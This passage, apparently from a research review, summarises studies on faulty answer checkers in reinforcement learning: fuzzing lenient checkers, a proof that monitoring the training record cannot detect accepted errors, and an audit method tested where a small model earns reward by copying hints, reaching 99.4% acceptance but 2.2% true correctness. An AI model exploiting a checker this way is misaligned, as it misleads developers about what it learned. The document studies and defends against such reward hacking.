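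Automatic checkers take less work to test, because a program can generate difficult cases for them. Ray (2026) used fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with large numbers of awkward inputs, in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. The program produces answers with known faults, such as a correct number followed by a different final answer, and gives them to a lenient checker and a strict one. Developers then read the cases that only the lenient checker accepts.

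Ray deliberately built bugs into the lenient checkers. On average, they accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none of them. Adding the checks one at a time showed which mattered most. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28 out of 120. For code, ignoring printed output cut the number of accepted wrong programs from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

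The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the correct number somewhere in the text but didn't mark a final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76% of all test cases, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third checker, for tool calls, also accepted no wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many answers the checker could read.

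Fuzzing ran on an ordinary computer and required no model training, so it takes little compute. But it finds only the kinds of fault someone thought to generate. Ray didn't train a language model with the repaired checkers, so the study doesn't measure how much they would improve a policy. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can complement fuzzing with a test aimed at it, such as renaming the trains.

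### Auditing what the checker accepts

Monitoring the rewards cannot replace an independent check of accepted answers. Moya and colleagues prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) by comparing a situation in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The problems, the model and the checker are the same in both, so the checker gives the same rewards and training produces the same record, including every answer, probability and parameter update. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in both situations.

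Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the record doesn't determine which ones. The researchers also prove that no adjustment calculated from the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. An adjustment that removes only errors in one situation removes only correct answers if the correct and wrong answers swap places.

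The proof assumes that nobody has any other information about what is correct, but in practice people often do. For example, anyone who reads a response that consists only of "Thought Process:" knows that it doesn't solve the problem. Monitoring can therefore still be useful, but the monitor needs some knowledge of the task that the checker lacks.

An audit supplies that knowledge by checking whether accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust training updates so that they push the model away from the errors the audit found, but only in directions that leave the growth in accepted answers unchanged for that step. If the audited errors represent the rest well, any probability taken from accepted errors then goes to correct answers.

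They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the checker would reject.

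| Training | Answers that were really correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, so judging by the rewards alone, training would have looked almost perfectly successful. Partial audits worked almost as well as full ones, probably because nearly all the errors were of one kind. If a model makes many unrelated errors, auditing a quarter of its answers may miss most of them. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the audits cover all accepted errors, and that the checker accepts every correct answer and doesn't change during training.

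In this task, a program could carry out the audits with almost no effort, but for legal advice or a large software project, an expert may need hours per answer. Estimating the error rate takes fewer audits than correcting the training. If an expert checks 300 accepted answers chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. An error that is rare at the start can become common as the policy changes, so the developer has to repeat the audit. The auditor also has to answer a wider question than the checker did, because an expert who looks only at the last two digits would approve every copied hint.
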